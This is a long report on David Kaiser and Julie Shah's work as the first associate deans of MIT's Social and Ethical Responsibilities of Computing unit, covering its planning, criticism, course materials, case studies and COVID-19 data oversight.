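# David Kaiser as founding associate dean of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing at MIT

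## How SERC was set up and what its associate deans were asked to do

David Kaiser is a physicist and historian of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). From September 2019 through August 2022, Kaiser and the roboticist Julie Shah were the first associate deans for Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), a unit of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing that works across the university. SERC aims to bring ethical, social and policy questions into the teaching, research and use of computing. Its planners summed up this aim as "habits of mind and action", meaning that people who build computing systems should routinely ask how those systems affect others and act on the answers.

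Kaiser teaches in two parts of MIT: he is a professor of physics, and he holds the Germeshausen chair in the history of science in the Program in Science, Technology and Society. At SERC, he filled the associate dean position meant for a scholar from the humanities or social sciences. MIT News reported in *Caspar Hare, Georgia Perakis named associate deans of Social and Ethical Responsibilities* that Kaiser would stay on as editor of SERC's case studies after his term ended.

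Shah earned three degrees at MIT and was an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics there in 2019. She researches systems in which people and machines work side by side, and she headed the Interactive Robotics Group in MIT's main computer science laboratory. She played a larger part than Kaiser in the planning that led to SERC, since she co-chaired the committee on which he sat.

MIT announced the College on 15 October 2018, with a $350 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman, chairman of the investment firm Blackstone, and a planned commitment of $1 billion. According to MIT News' *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future* (2018), it was the university's most significant structural change since the early 1950s, and it would bring 50 new faculty posts, half of them joint with existing departments. For the College's work on ethics, MIT promised graduate fellowships in ethics and AI,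 seed grants for faculty and forums on AI policy, but it did not yet mention associate deans or a unit to carry out that work.

### From the announcement to the 2020 plan

Planning began in earnest on 7 February 2019, when the provost, MIT's chief academic officer, created five working groups. Schmidt (2019) announced them in a letter, *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing Working Groups and Idea Bank*, which assigned one group each to organizational structure, faculty appointments, curriculum, infrastructure, and the social implications and responsibilities of computing. Shah and Melissa Nobles, a political scientist and MIT's dean of humanities, arts and social sciences, co-chaired the group on social implications.

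Kaiser was one of the working group's 19 members. The others included computer scientists, the head of the philosophy faculty, a management scholar, MIT's chaplain, a graduate student and an undergraduate. They split into one subgroup on teaching and another on research and outside engagement, and consulted people at Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere. Their report, *Working Group on Social Implications and Responsibilities of Computing Final Report* (Shah and Nobles, 2019), was dated 5 August, and MIT released it ten days later with the reports of the other four groups. It listed options without choosing among them. The Tech's *College of Computing Task Force working group final reports available* (2019) reported that the provost's next steps still included working out how to integrate teaching and research on the societal implications of computing.

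The College's first dean, the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, arrived that August. MIT named Kaiser and Shah associate deans in September, while Huttenlocher was still drafting the College's structure. The College's *MIT Reshapes Itself to Shape the Future* reports that the planning took 73 dean's meetings over the spring, summer and fall. The College published the finished document, *Organizational Structure*, on 30 January 2020.

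Kaiser and Shah therefore held office for about four months before SERC had a published design. The College explained in the 2020 plan that it had filled the deputy and associate dean posts early to start implementation. Huttenlocher told O'Neill (2020), in *Computing college forms bit by bit*, "We are building this plane and flying it at the same time."

The deans' three-year term ended on 31 August 2022, so it must have begun in September 2019. Because of the overlap, some accounts date the associate deanship from 2020, the year of the plan. MIT News' *Brian Hedden named co-associate dean of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing* also places SERC's inception in that year.

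### The reasoning of the 2019 working group

The working group treated ethics, societal implications and policy as separate frames, each with its own methods and ways of teaching, and illustrated the difference with privacy. Ethics draws on moral philosophy and concerns what is right or just, such as whether a particular use of personal data is proper or whether an engineer ought to help design a system that puts privacy at risk. The study of societal implications belongs to the history of technology and the social sciences. It covers effects, such as how markets govern the use of data and how a system's design changes what its users choose. Policy concerns rules and the systems that have to satisfy them, so it includes technical work as well as advice to lawmakers and companies.

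As a result, no single discipline can cover all the relevant issues. A philosopher who visits a programming class can teach students to argue about whether a use of data is fair, but may know little about data markets or what a regulator needs. Shah had made a similar point in MIT News' *3 Questions* in May 2019, when she rejected a "service model" in which one discipline exists to train computing students in social issues. She wanted different fields to learn each other's language and develop courses and research together.

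On teaching, the group favored embedded ethics, which puts ethical and social questions into existing technical courses. Shah and Nobles called this "far better" for the College's mission than one stand-alone ethics class, required or optional. Their argument focused largely on the obstacles to embedding. Some MIT instructors already added such material voluntarily, but they had no systematic support and often felt that it competed with their technical content, and many were out of touch with current research on computing's social effects. One model was MIT's communications requirement, which was spread through the undergraduate curriculum. Another was Harvard's program, in which graduate students in philosophy taught ethics modules in many computer science classes.

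The report does not compare how much students learn under the two arrangements. Its preference was the judgment of experienced teachers who had looked at other universities, and should be weighed as such. The group still wanted separate courses. It proposed new first-year classes, concentrations and certificates on the subject, and noted that an existing MIT program taught ethics for engineers to more than a tenth of undergraduates.

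The most useful part of the report for judging SERC is a short list headed "possible unsuccessful futures", in which the group described three ways the effort could fail:

- The College could come to treat ethical and social perspectives as a service supplied by some outside unit, or keep them in-house but at lower prestige.
- The effort could produce a new, closed-off discipline whose scholars study the ethics of computing without reaching the rest of MIT's teaching and research.
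- Nothing could change, and ethical questions could remain peripheral to the College's work.

It is hard to guard against all of these at once. Putting the work inside the College prevents outsourcing, and not giving it its own department makes a silo less likely. But a unit without a department has no courses or degrees of its own and little prestige to offer, so it has less power to make ethical questions less marginal. The group knew that status was part of the problem. Faculty and students had told its members about peers and supervisors who saw policy or ethics as "a distraction from the real work".

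### What the plan gave the associate deans

Section 8 of the 2020 plan set five objectives for SERC:

- foster collaboration between scientists and engineers on one side and social scientists and humanists on the other;
- help faculty develop courses and curricula together, and avoid a cursory, "check the box" treatment of ethics;
- help researchers understand the social and ethical implications of their work, as an adviser and not an enforcer;
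- work with government and companies on computing policy and practice, with particular attention to AI;
- address the effects of computing on people who do not intend to make a profession of it.

None of these gave the associate deans anything to decide. The job was to bring people together, commission material and offer help.

The College had two associate deans because, its planners wrote, too few people had a good understanding of both the social and technological considerations. They asked for one dean from a social science or humanities field and one from engineering, science or computing. The equal titles also partly addressed, at least on paper, the working group's worry about lower prestige. The planners called for this arrangement "at least initially".

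SERC was supposed to influence both research and teaching, which the College divided between two deputy deans. Daniela Rus oversaw its research laboratories, and Asu Ozdaglar oversaw its academic units. Kaiser and Shah therefore coordinated with both deputies but reported only to Huttenlocher, the head of the College. This gave them direct access to him but also made them dependent on one person, whose approval they needed even for the members of their advisory committee. They recommended a mix of students, faculty and researchers from across MIT, drawn partly from the old working group.

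The greatest limit on the associate deans was that MIT's departments and programs control their own classes and degree requirements, apart from the requirements common to all undergraduates. MIT's schools, except the business school, have no direct role in the curriculum, and the planners gave the College no more power than the schools had. They proposed the Common Ground, a teaching collaborative through which several departments could offer computing classes together, and expected SERC to work closely with it. Even there, departments kept control over the content of their classes and who taught them.

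Nobody in SERC had the authority to require ethical material in a course, so an associate dean who wanted it in a machine learning course had to persuade the people who taught it. Kaiser nonetheless wanted "substantial, unavoidable moments" throughout undergraduate training that would equip students to analyze problems of social and ethical responsibility, as he said in *A responsible path to computing advances* (Zimmerman, 2020).

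Among the working group's options, Shah and Nobles had listed a requirement that all projects in MIT's undergraduate research program engage with ethical and social questions, for instance in the proposal or a final report. The planners also did not adopt this requirement, and the 2020 plan left undergraduate research unchanged. SERC started instead with two pilots, a series of case studies and an interdisciplinary community for discussion and consultation.

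### Criticism in 2019, and how far the plan answered it

Members of MIT had by then been arguing about the College's commitment to ethics for most of a year, often in *The Tech*, the student newspaper. Mark Goldman, a graduate student in chemical engineering, opened the argument there with a column titled *College of Computing working groups are missing experts on ethics*. He objected that MIT had assigned ethics to one of five working groups and so separated it from the discussions of faculty posts, computing resources and curriculum. Among more than 100 committee members, he found nobody from MIT's Office of Religious, Spiritual, and Ethical Life or from the Algorithmic Justice League, a group known for its research on bias in AI.

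Goldman asked the provost how much of the billion dollars, and how many of the 50 new posts, would go to ethics. The provost replied that the answers would come from the working groups, whose co-chairs would meet regularly and could raise ethical considerations with one another. Goldman followed up with a column in The Tech, *Ethical change requires more than a billion dollars* (2019), suggesting an ethical review board for corporate-funded research and asking the administration to collect data before and after any change to the required curriculum.

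Within months, one of these complaints no longer applied. The working group's final report lists Kirstin Boswell-Ford, MIT's chaplain and the director of the office that Goldman had found missing, as a member. It lists no one as affiliated with the Algorithmic Justice League.

The complaint about isolation had more support. In The Tech's summary of the five final reports, ethical and social questions appear only under the group assigned to them, though a news summary is weak evidence of what the other groups discussed. In the 2020 plan, the College responded to the general point by writing that SERC should change computing education and research across MIT, not merely form a separate area. It did not answer Goldman's more concrete questions. Section 8 contains no budget for SERC, no reserved faculty posts and no measures of success. The 25 joint posts were to go to five or six interdisciplinary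 areas that MIT would choose later, with no guarantee that ethics would be among them.

A different worry concerned Huttenlocher, the new dean. He sat on the boards of Amazon and the glassmaker Corning and chaired the board of the MacArthur Foundation (*Dan Huttenlocher named College of Computing dean*, The Tech, 2019). Richard Stallman, a free-software campaigner who was then a visiting scientist at MIT, raised the Amazon seat in a letter to The Tech, *How will the College of Computing teach ethics...?* (2019). He inferred that Huttenlocher had no strong objection to Amazon's treatment of its users and workers, though he admitted he was guessing. He mainly asked whether the College would teach students to see possible injustice in such practices, or would legitimize them by concentrating on more obscure problems.

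The plan did not settle that question. Its sections on leadership and on SERC do not mention outside directorships, and they place SERC under the dean alone. SERC's independence therefore depended on Huttenlocher's restraint, though none of this is evidence that he ever steered it away from a subject.

Faculty in the humanities and social sciences had their own grievance, which they aired at a faculty meeting on 20 November 2019, less than three months after Kaiser and Shah took office. Susan Silbey, a professor of anthropology, had chaired the MIT faculty when the College was announced and had sat on the steering committee for the working groups. She said MIT had advertised the College as having three legs, but "you keep putting the social aspects on a shorter leg" (The Tech, *College of Computing discussed during Nov. 20 faculty meeting*, 2019).

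Caroline Jones, a professor of architecture, presented a statement she had written with Sherry Turkle, a professor of science, technology and society. They called for an independent center within the College to address the societal implications of technology. Huttenlocher answered that it was necessary to separate MIT-wide initiatives from the specific needs of the College.

The January 2020 plan included no such center. The closest proposal was a Center for Advanced Studies of Computing, which would host visiting fellows on projects in any of the College's three areas, including ethics, if MIT could raise the money. The College also committed to hiring more people on the "society" side of its Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, and acknowledged that this side had so far been a small part of the institute's hiring.

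### The successors

Caspar Hare, a philosopher, and Georgia Perakis, a professor of management and operations research at MIT's Sloan School of Management, succeeded Kaiser and Shah on 1 September 2022. By late 2024 MIT was listing Nikos Trichakis, who also works on operations at Sloan, as interim associate dean alongside Hare. Hare stepped down on 1 September 2025 after a three-year term. Brian Hedden, another philosopher, succeeded him on 16 January 2026, according to MIT News. The provost's office also records Hedden's appointment in MIT's *Leadership announcements from around the Institute*. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Leadership and Administration* lists Hedden and Trichakis as the two associate deans, without "interim" in Trichakis's title.

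SERC still pairs a humanities post with a technical one, but the disciplines of the people who hold them have changed. A historian held the humanities post first and philosophers have held it since, which in the working group's terms is a move from societal implications toward ethics. The technical post has gone from an engineer who designs robotic systems to two business-school professors who apply mathematical models to problems such as pricing and supply chains. Whether that still counts as "engineering, science or computing" depends on how broadly the phrase is read. On the humanities side, Hedden has a link to computing because he holds a position that the College shares between philosophy and the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, one of the joint posts that Goldman had asked about in 2019.

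## How SERC put social and ethical questions into MIT courses

SERC could not require instructors to teach anything, so Kaiser and Shah helped them write new material for their courses, often short enough to fit into an existing syllabus. In his November 2021 slides, *Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC)*, Kaiser called the approach a "fractal model" that would make the material "inescapable".

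A fractal is a shape whose pattern repeats at different scales. In a curriculum, the smallest scale might be one new question in an existing problem set. The larger scales are a lab exercise, a final project, a module lasting several classes, and a whole course on the subject. A student who never chose an ethics course would still encounter ethical questions while learning to program or studying political science.

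This could work without a requirement if enough instructors took part. If one course in ten included such material and a student took 32 courses chosen at random, the chance of missing it every time would be 0.9^32, or about 3 percent. But students choose courses mostly within their own field, so someone whose department took no part could still miss the material.

### How an action group worked

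Much of the new material came from action groups, teams of faculty from different departments. Kaiser told MIT News in August 2021 that each had eight to 12 members and that SERC had modeled them on workshops at MIT's Teaching and Learning Laboratory. SERC had launched five groups by then. Some worked on public policy or antiracism, and others on "active learning projects", in which students do exercises instead of listening to a lecture.

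*Learning to think critically about machine learning*, an April 2022 MIT News article, describes how SERC invited about a dozen faculty members each semester. Kaiser and Shah chose them partly for how well they might work together. The members formed groups of two or three, found a shared interest and spent the term writing material about it. Each member then took something back to their own course. Shah considered the relationships between colleagues the core of the process, more important than any single assignment.

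In the 2020–21 academic year, at least nine faculty members used material from the active learning groups in their courses. Five taught electrical engineering and computer science, two came from Kaiser's program in science, technology and society, one came from political science and one came from urban studies.

One subgroup worked on 6.864, an advanced course on natural language processing, the use of computers to analyze human language. In spring 2021 Jacob Andreas, the computer scientist who taught the course, worked with Catherine D'Ignazio, who studies data and cities, and Harini Suresh, a doctoral student in computer science. They discussed the result on a podcast from MIT OpenCourseWare, the university's free online library of teaching material.

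Andreas was dissatisfied with how machine learning classes usually handled data. Students received restaurant reviews already labeled positive or negative and trained a program to predict the labels. Nobody asked who had applied the labels or how. The same students might later build a system to detect "toxic" comments, where people disagree much more about the right label.

For the new assignment, students wrote instructions for labeling a dataset and then tried to follow one another's. Suresh said that students sometimes came up with drastically different categories for the same problem, and that many were surprised at how often they had to rely on personal judgment. Andreas was struck by how many said they had never done an assignment like it, though they were college seniors or graduate students. The instructors' impressions of what students wrote suggest that the exercise covered something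 missing from earlier courses, but they cannot show whether anyone later treated data differently.

In 6.031, Software Construction, Rob Miller and the philosopher Abby Jaques asked students to consider a change to how a social media site ranks posts. Students had to identify the main benefits and harms, say who would receive each, and look for a fairer distribution. In 6.170, Software Studio, Daniel Jackson and the graduate student Serena Booth introduced ethics early in the term and gave students a protocol for making decisions as they designed software, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Instructor Insights* (2026). A political science course ended with a simulated national security crisis that took two 80-minute classes.

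### The labs in Introduction to Machine Learning

SERC's largest documented teaching project was in 6.036, Introduction to Machine Learning, which had weekly labs. Shah told MIT News that a team of graduate students had redesigned all 12 labs, and that 600 students, nearly 15 percent of MIT's undergraduates, had taken the course in spring 2021. MIT News later gave that term's enrollment as "more than 500". By the same calculation, 500 students would be about 12 percent of undergraduates.

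Andreas had begun the project in fall 2019, before SERC had a published plan. Three graduate students then led much of the work: Booth, who worked in Shah's robotics group; Marion Boulicault, a philosopher; and Rodrigo Ochigame, from MIT's doctoral program in history, anthropology, and science, technology and society. Dheekshita Kumar, a teaching assistant, worked closely with them on the material, and Leslie Kaelbling was the instructor. SERC's standard action groups were made up of faculty, but Shah said it had adapted its process because the course was so large and time was short.

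The team went through the labs one at a time, looking for questions that fit each week's technical topic. They also helped the teaching assistants prepare to lead discussions about race, gender and surveillance. Booth said the main difficulty was motivation, because the students had come to learn about things like loss functions (formulas that measure a model's errors), not ethics. In response, the team made the social questions part of the technical ones.

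One lab dealt with features, the pieces of information that a model receives about each case. Students discussed the advantages and disadvantages of several definitions of fairness, and then decided which features a fair model should use.

A made-up example shows why this is also a technical problem. A bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A model that predicts perfectly approves 60 and 40. It makes no errors about either group, so it is fair if fairness means equal error rates but not if it means equal approval rates. To approve 50 from each group, the bank must turn down ten people in the first group who would repay and lend to ten in the second who would not. Better prediction cannot remove this conflict, so someone has to choose between the two definitions. Removing group membership from the model's inputs may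 not help, since a home address can reveal much of the same information.

By April 2022, MIT had published four of the labs, and a new team was revising the other eight in response to comments from instructors and students. The course has since become 6.390. *6.390 Introduction to Machine Learning (Formerly 6.036)* (Kaelbling, Booth and colleagues, 2026) offers seven labs for download, four from fall 2021 and three from fall 2022. The later labs include one on Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined, and one on value alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what people actually want.

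### How Kaiser and Shah produced the case studies

Instructors outside the action groups could also use SERC's case studies, which Kaiser and Shah began publishing in February 2021. Park (2021) wrote in *Fostering ethical thinking in computing* that instructors could add one case to an existing course, combine several into a module, or build a new course around them. The cases therefore suited several levels of the fractal model.

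Kaiser and Shah edited the series and commissioned cases from people who researched the subject at MIT and elsewhere. Each case was to be based on original research and run to about 4,000 words, with notes and references. Authors could choose the format, such as a magazine-style article, a dialogue or a role-playing game. The editors also sought topics from outside the United States and the perspectives of people affected by a technology as well as its designers.

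Four to six senior MIT researchers then reviewed each submission, half of them from computing and data science and half from the humanities, arts and social sciences. Most belonged to the series' editorial board, which had 55 members from 19 departments, labs and centers. An author could therefore expect questions about the history or the moral argument as well as the technical explanation. Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote one of the first four cases, said the reviews had made it significantly stronger.

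Undergraduate volunteers reviewed the cases too, judging whether each was balanced, whether students in different fields could follow it, and which courses might use it. They also helped write homework problems and projects to go with the cases. One project had students explore Facebook's tool for buying advertisements, alongside a case on how advertisers target people.

This process checked the quality of the text but could not measure how many instructors assigned a case or what their students learned from it. The cases are free to read under Creative Commons licenses, which makes them easy to adopt but their use harder to track.

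### Seven sources of harm

Suresh also wrote a case for the summer 2021 issue with the computer scientist John Guttag. It concerns harm from machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data and uses them to make predictions. People often blame such harm on "biased data". Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning*, life cycle, the research paper behind the case, instead identified seven places where it can arise, from the collection of data to the use of the finished system:

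- Historical bias is present in the world before anyone collects data. A program that learns the meanings of words from ordinary text may associate nurses with women and engineers with men, even if the text is a perfect sample of what people write.
- Representation bias arises when the data contain too few examples of some people or places. A program trained mostly on photographs from North America and Europe may fail to recognize a wedding in India.
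- Measurement bias comes from using a poor stand-in for the thing that matters. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record who was arrested, which also depends on where the police patrol.
- Aggregation bias results from applying one model to groups for whom the same data mean different things. A general language program may read a post by a young person in Chicago as a threat when it quotes a local rapper.
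- Learning bias comes from choices made in training. Shrinking a model so that it runs faster may barely change its overall accuracy while making it much worse on rare cases.
- Evaluation bias arises when the test data do not resemble the people on whom the system will be used. A face-analysis program can score well on a test with few pictures of dark-skinned women and still fail them often.
- Deployment bias occurs when people use a system for something other than its intended purpose, such as when a judge uses a prediction of reoffending to decide how long a sentence should be.

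A high overall test score can hide a program's poor performance on a small group. For example, a program might be right 99 percent of the time for one group, which supplies 95 percent of the test cases, and 70 percent of the time for another, which supplies the rest. Its overall score would be about 97.6 percent, and a developer who looked only at that number would think the program was excellent.

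The classification is useful because different problems need different remedies. Collecting more photographs can correct a dataset that lacks Indian weddings, but collecting more arrest records repeats the measurement problem. Changing the data or the model will not stop a judge from misusing a prediction. Kaiser cited the case in November 2021 to argue that the term "algorithmic bias" is too narrow for problems that occur at every stage.

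One of his examples was a collection of emails from Enron, the Texas energy company that collapsed in 2001. US regulators released the emails in 2003, and researchers have used them in more than 20,000 academic studies. They were free and easy to obtain, but the employees of one failing company are a poor sample of people who write email, a problem Suresh and Guttag call representation bias.

### The series, the free collection and the scholars up to 2026

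SERC continued publishing the case studies after Kaiser and Shah left office. In February 2026, MIT News still described the series as appearing twice a year. The newest cases in MIT OpenCourseWare's *AI and Algorithms* (2026) date from summer 2025 and include one by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on how generative AI works and fails. Another case from that summer is about the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

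Kaiser kept editing the series after his term, according to an undated Sunnylands biography, *David Kaiser*. *David Kaiser*, a page from MIT's Program in Science, Technology, and Society, also lists him as series editor, but it is out of date because it still calls him an associate dean. There is good evidence that he remained editor after August 2022, but only weak evidence that he holds the post in 2026.

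The OpenCourseWare collection, which MIT first published in 2022 and reissued in spring 2026, combines the cases with assignments, labs and class activities. Anyone can download the material, and instructors elsewhere can adapt it. The collection also lists who wrote each item, showing how much of the work came from faculty and graduate students other than the two deans.

Kaiser and Shah launched the SERC Scholars Program in the summer of 2021 with funding from the McGovern Foundation. It gave students and postdoctoral researchers paid, part-time work on SERC's projects. Helping faculty write course material was a central part of the job, and MIT News described the graduate students who worked on the machine learning labs as SERC Scholars. In its call for 2023–24 scholars, MIT still listed developing and testing course material among their tasks, and offered five projects.

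MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *SERC scholars program*, the call for 2026–27, does not include that task. It offers 15 projects, each led by a postdoctoral researcher. Scholars commit to three to five hours a week for a full year, and MIT pays undergraduates $16 an hour and graduate students $25.

Many of the projects resemble small seminars. In one, scholars decide what it should mean for a program to play a game well, then build the program. In another, they read about how programming has changed scientific work, and in a third, they study whether large technology companies have acquired state-like powers. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *SERC Projects, 2026-2027* lists final papers, prototypes, surveys and articles for the public as possible results.

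SERC still works with faculty on course material, but the scholars now seem to spend most of their time on their own group's subject and less on writing for other people's courses. They probably learn more about that subject than a student who answers one question in a weekly lab. But the group work reaches fewer students, since a few people redesigning a large course can affect hundreds who never applied to join a group.

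### What MIT counted

In April 2022, MIT News reported that Kaiser and Shah had worked with about 80 faculty members since the program began. More than 2,100 students had taken courses with new SERC content in the previous year, about 500 of them through courses in the humanities, architecture and management schools. In August, when it announced the deans' successors, MIT News reported that 60 undergraduates, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers had joined the scholars program in the past year.

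SERC reached 2,100 students in a year, which was still far from making its material inescapable. Even if all of them were undergraduates, they would be only about half of the undergraduate body implied by Shah's percentage, and some were probably graduate students. But undergraduates usually spend four years at MIT, so more of them would meet the material at some point than in any single year. The total also depended on a few large courses. One semester of 6.036 had about a quarter as many students as the year's total.

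These figures measure exposure. A student who spent a term on an ethics project counts the same as one who answered a single question, or who enrolled and skipped that lab. The figure of 500 is based on where students took a course, so it may include engineers taking a humanities class.

SERC's two deans had described different goals in the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Impact Report 2019–2020* (2020), and whether the numbers amount to success depends on the goal. Kaiser called collaboration across disciplines "both a goal and a measure of our success", and recruiting 80 faculty members in under three years is evidence of progress by that standard. Shah wanted students to understand that technology alone cannot solve many problems and that tools have values built into them, but enrollment figures don't measure that understanding.

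MIT News reported no test of what students had learned, although Goldman had asked in 2019 for data from before and after any change to the required curriculum. Feedback on the machine learning labs helped a new team improve them, but it did not establish whether the labs worked. SERC's figures do not compare embedded ethics with a separate course, so they do not support the 2019 working group's belief that embedding is better.

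Suresh wondered on the podcast how one assignment on social concerns compared with addressing them in a small part of every assignment, or with a class devoted mainly to the subject. A course as large as 6.036 would be a good place to test part of this. Instructors could give some lab sections ethical questions all term and others a single longer assignment, then give both groups an unfamiliar design problem months later and see who noticed the possible harms without a prompt.

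## How SERC's deans reviewed data use and proposed new checks on research

In its 2020 plan, the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing asked SERC to support researchers as "an advisor or consultant rather than an enforcer", and cited the institutional review board as an example of an approach more focused on enforcement.

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that decides whether research on human subjects may go ahead. MIT's is the Committee on the Use of Humans as Experimental Subjects (COUHES). According to slides from a 2010 course on MIT OpenCourseWare, the boards get their power from the Common Rule, a US regulation that covers all federally funded research on people. The boards examine each study's methods and consent procedures, and they review the study again every year.

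Researchers cannot run a study if COUHES withholds approval, but they could ignore SERC's advice or never ask for it. Researchers may, however, admit doubts more freely to an adviser who cannot block their work, and may do so while the design is still easy to change. But those who worry least about harm are also the least likely to ask for advice.

Less than three months after the College published its plan, the COVID-19 pandemic gave Kaiser and Shah a job with more power than this.

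### Reviewing the campus COVID-19 system

On 20 April 2020, the College's leaders warned MIT's senior leadership that reopening the campus safely would require frequently collecting data from large numbers of people. Some of the data could be sensitive, so they asked for "careful and rigorous oversight" by people from many disciplines. The Legal, Ethical, and Equity Committee for MIT Campus Planning (LEE) began meeting that month. Kaiser and Shah chaired it with Mark DiVincenzo, MIT's vice president and general counsel.

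COUHES could not do most of this work because federal law defines research as systematic inquiry that yields generalizable knowledge, and running a campus usually doesn't qualify. In one project that spring, 240 students and staff in MIT's residence halls volunteered for weekly tests so that researchers could learn how common the virus was and how it spread. This was research, and COUHES approved it. Another project that spring, the MIT Covid-19 Response System, was a dashboard to show MIT's leaders where on campus the risk of infection was rising. It was a management tool rather than research, even though it could draw on equally sensitive information.

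According to MIT News' *Taking an MIT approach to a return to campus*, the dashboard would combine anonymized data from COVID-19 tests, badge readers at building entrances, people's reports of their own health, and cleaning and facilities records. Researchers from the MIT Quest for Intelligence and Lincoln Laboratory were building it. MIT cautioned on LEE's web page that no researcher's own agenda should drive campus operations.

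LEE had 16 members, including the three chairs. The members included a historian, a philosopher (Caspar Hare, who later succeeded Kaiser at SERC), computer scientists, administrators, a second lawyer from DiVincenzo's office and the presidents of MIT's undergraduate and graduate student bodies. The committee began with three student members and later had four. Neither published membership list identifies anyone as representing MIT's service workers or the surrounding cities, though LEE's principles specifically called for protecting both groups.

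LEE wrote those principles in a memo of 14 May, which MIT (2020) reproduced in slides. The committee judged each proposal on safety, privacy and equity, and under each heading considered the law and MIT's policies and ethical standards.

Under LEE's safety principles, MIT was not to impose risks that people could not reasonably be expected to accept, or to reward people for taking them. For LEE, these risks included unspoken pressure, such as a student's sense that a supervisor wanted everyone back in the lab. LEE also asked MIT to pay special attention to essential employees who could not work from home. The equity principles dealt largely with people who could not return for reasons such as illness, disability or childcare. MIT was to give them meaningful ways to take part from a distance and avoid treating remote work as marginal.

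The privacy principles were the strictest. Before collecting anything, MIT had to tell people how it would use their data, including any possible reuse, and who would have access. Every project had to register with LEE and get its approval before collecting or analyzing data. LEE also had to approve anyone who would see the data, even with the names removed. Any research use had to go to COUHES. MIT would delete the data once they were no longer needed for operations, unless it had an approved reason to keep them, and would shut down the sensors once the emergency was under control.

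*Data collection to inform a return to campus*, a letter of 8 July from Zuber and Waitz (2020), is the best public record of a LEE decision. LEE and the chairs of MIT's information technology committee had approved four data sources for the dashboard, all without names attached: departments' plans for building access, daily badge records, maps of the campus, and floor plans from research groups. The dashboard's builders could use them to estimate how crowded a building was and how many people were entering it. People could opt out through the app that controlled campus access, and any expansion would need another LEE review.

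Only the badge records appear on both the June and July lists, so the first approval covered neither test results nor health statements. The builders may have asked for the less sensitive data first, since Zuber and Waitz also promised details of further datasets that the project would request over time. The lists therefore don't show whether LEE turned down the other data. Waitz was one of the dashboard's two leaders, so the letter is an account by the side under review.

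LEE also approved a pilot that tested wastewater from seven buildings daily in fall 2020, according to MIT News' *MIT begins testing wastewater to help detect Covid-19 on campus*. The samples could not identify individuals, and MIT said it would not quarantine a building because of a result, though it might ask people there to get tested sooner than planned.

Other LEE memos covered compulsory virus testing, a health form for returning researchers and how to discuss the return with a lab group, but the slides list only their titles. None of these accounts describes a proposal that LEE rejected or changed. People may have revised their plans in private before asking for a decision, so the lack of public refusals is weak evidence that LEE approved everything. MIT's announcements came too early in the pandemic to show whether the university kept its promise to delete the data.

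MIT's chancellor, Cynthia Barnhart, told a faculty meeting that September that MIT had needed "the advice of a group of experts" on the legal, ethical and equity effects of its plans, according to The Tech's *Barnhart discusses COVID-19 response, next steps at faculty meeting*. LEE also had formal authority over projects, which could not begin collecting data without its approval. SERC did not acquire this authority, which belonged to a university committee with the general counsel among its chairs and applied to campus operations in an emergency.

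### The 2021 roadmap

A year later, Kaiser and Shah helped propose a permanent form of review for research. They co-chaired a SERC action group on computing, data and antiracism, whose 12 other members came from fields such as literature, anthropology, political science, urban planning and computer science. The group's *Roadmap for an MIT Initiative on Computing, Data, and Racial Justice*, dated spring 2021 (MIT, 2021), called for a university-wide effort to make computing "actively antiracist", partly to counter historical bias in data.

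One proposal was to investigate computing projects after they had caused harm. The group's model was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its specialists look for an accident's causes and publish a report with recommendations, which companies, regulators and teachers can use. Some large technology companies investigated their own failures, but the field had no shared process for doing so. The group wanted MIT to create one, publish the findings openly and begin with academic research, because it expected companies to take longer.

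Slides that Kaiser presented that November include a case well suited to this kind of investigation. Police in the United States had wrongly arrested several Black men after facial recognition programs misidentified them. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested 189 such algorithms and found that false matches were about 100 times as common for people from some parts of the world as for others. Kaiser attributed the arrests to both poor technical calibration and officers' failure to follow procedures, so examining the software alone would not fully explain them.

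The comparison with transport is imperfect because US law allows the NTSB to demand evidence, even though it cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. The MIT group did not explain how its investigators would get code, data or emails from an unwilling lab. Researchers might also be slow to report their own mistakes if the findings would be public.

The group also proposed a new body to review research in computing and data science before it could cause harm. IRBs grew out of abuses in medical and social research, such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The boards therefore focus on what happens to people while researchers collect data from them. Someone who builds a facial recognition program from photographs already on the internet never meets the people in them or asks for their consent. The harm may come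 later, when someone else uses the program for surveillance.

COUHES didn't review the campus dashboard because it wasn't research, and LEE filled that gap. The photograph project falls into a different one. It is plainly research, but it can still avoid full review because the federal rules described in the 2010 slides exempt studies of existing data that are public or have had identifying details removed.

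The Enron emails, which Kaiser used to illustrate biased data, also show why public data can need review. The release contained 1.6 million messages from 158 executives, and employees had only a limited time to opt out. According to Kaiser's slides, researchers were still finding roughly 10,000 pieces of sensitive information in the emails, including Social Security and bank account numbers. More than 99 percent of the people whose emails were in the collection never faced legal action.

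The group wanted the new body to draw on LEE's experience and include faculty, students and staff from all five of MIT's schools. The group noted that professional societies in computer vision and language processing were considering similar reviews. But it left the hardest design questions open, including which projects would need review and whether the reviewers could reject one. Reviewing all computing research that uses data about people would be an enormous amount of work, and reviewers cannot foresee every use of a dataset. Giving the body power to reject projects would have brought it much closer to the kind of enforcement that SERC was supposed to avoid under the 2020 plan.

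There is no public sign that MIT created the review body. The SERC section of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Impact Report 2020–2021* (2021) covers the case studies, the scholars program and a forum on AI policy, but does not mention this proposal. The omission is weak evidence because such reports are partly publicity, but the report would probably have mentioned a new power to review research across MIT.

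### Two tools for researchers

In November 2021, Kaiser presented research plans that kept part of the roadmap. SERC had assembled a team to write after-incident reports on the unintended consequences of computing, with members from computer science, robotics, law, urban planning, architecture, philosophy and the history of technology. Its first study would look at how combining datasets, including records of people's movements, could reveal private health information.

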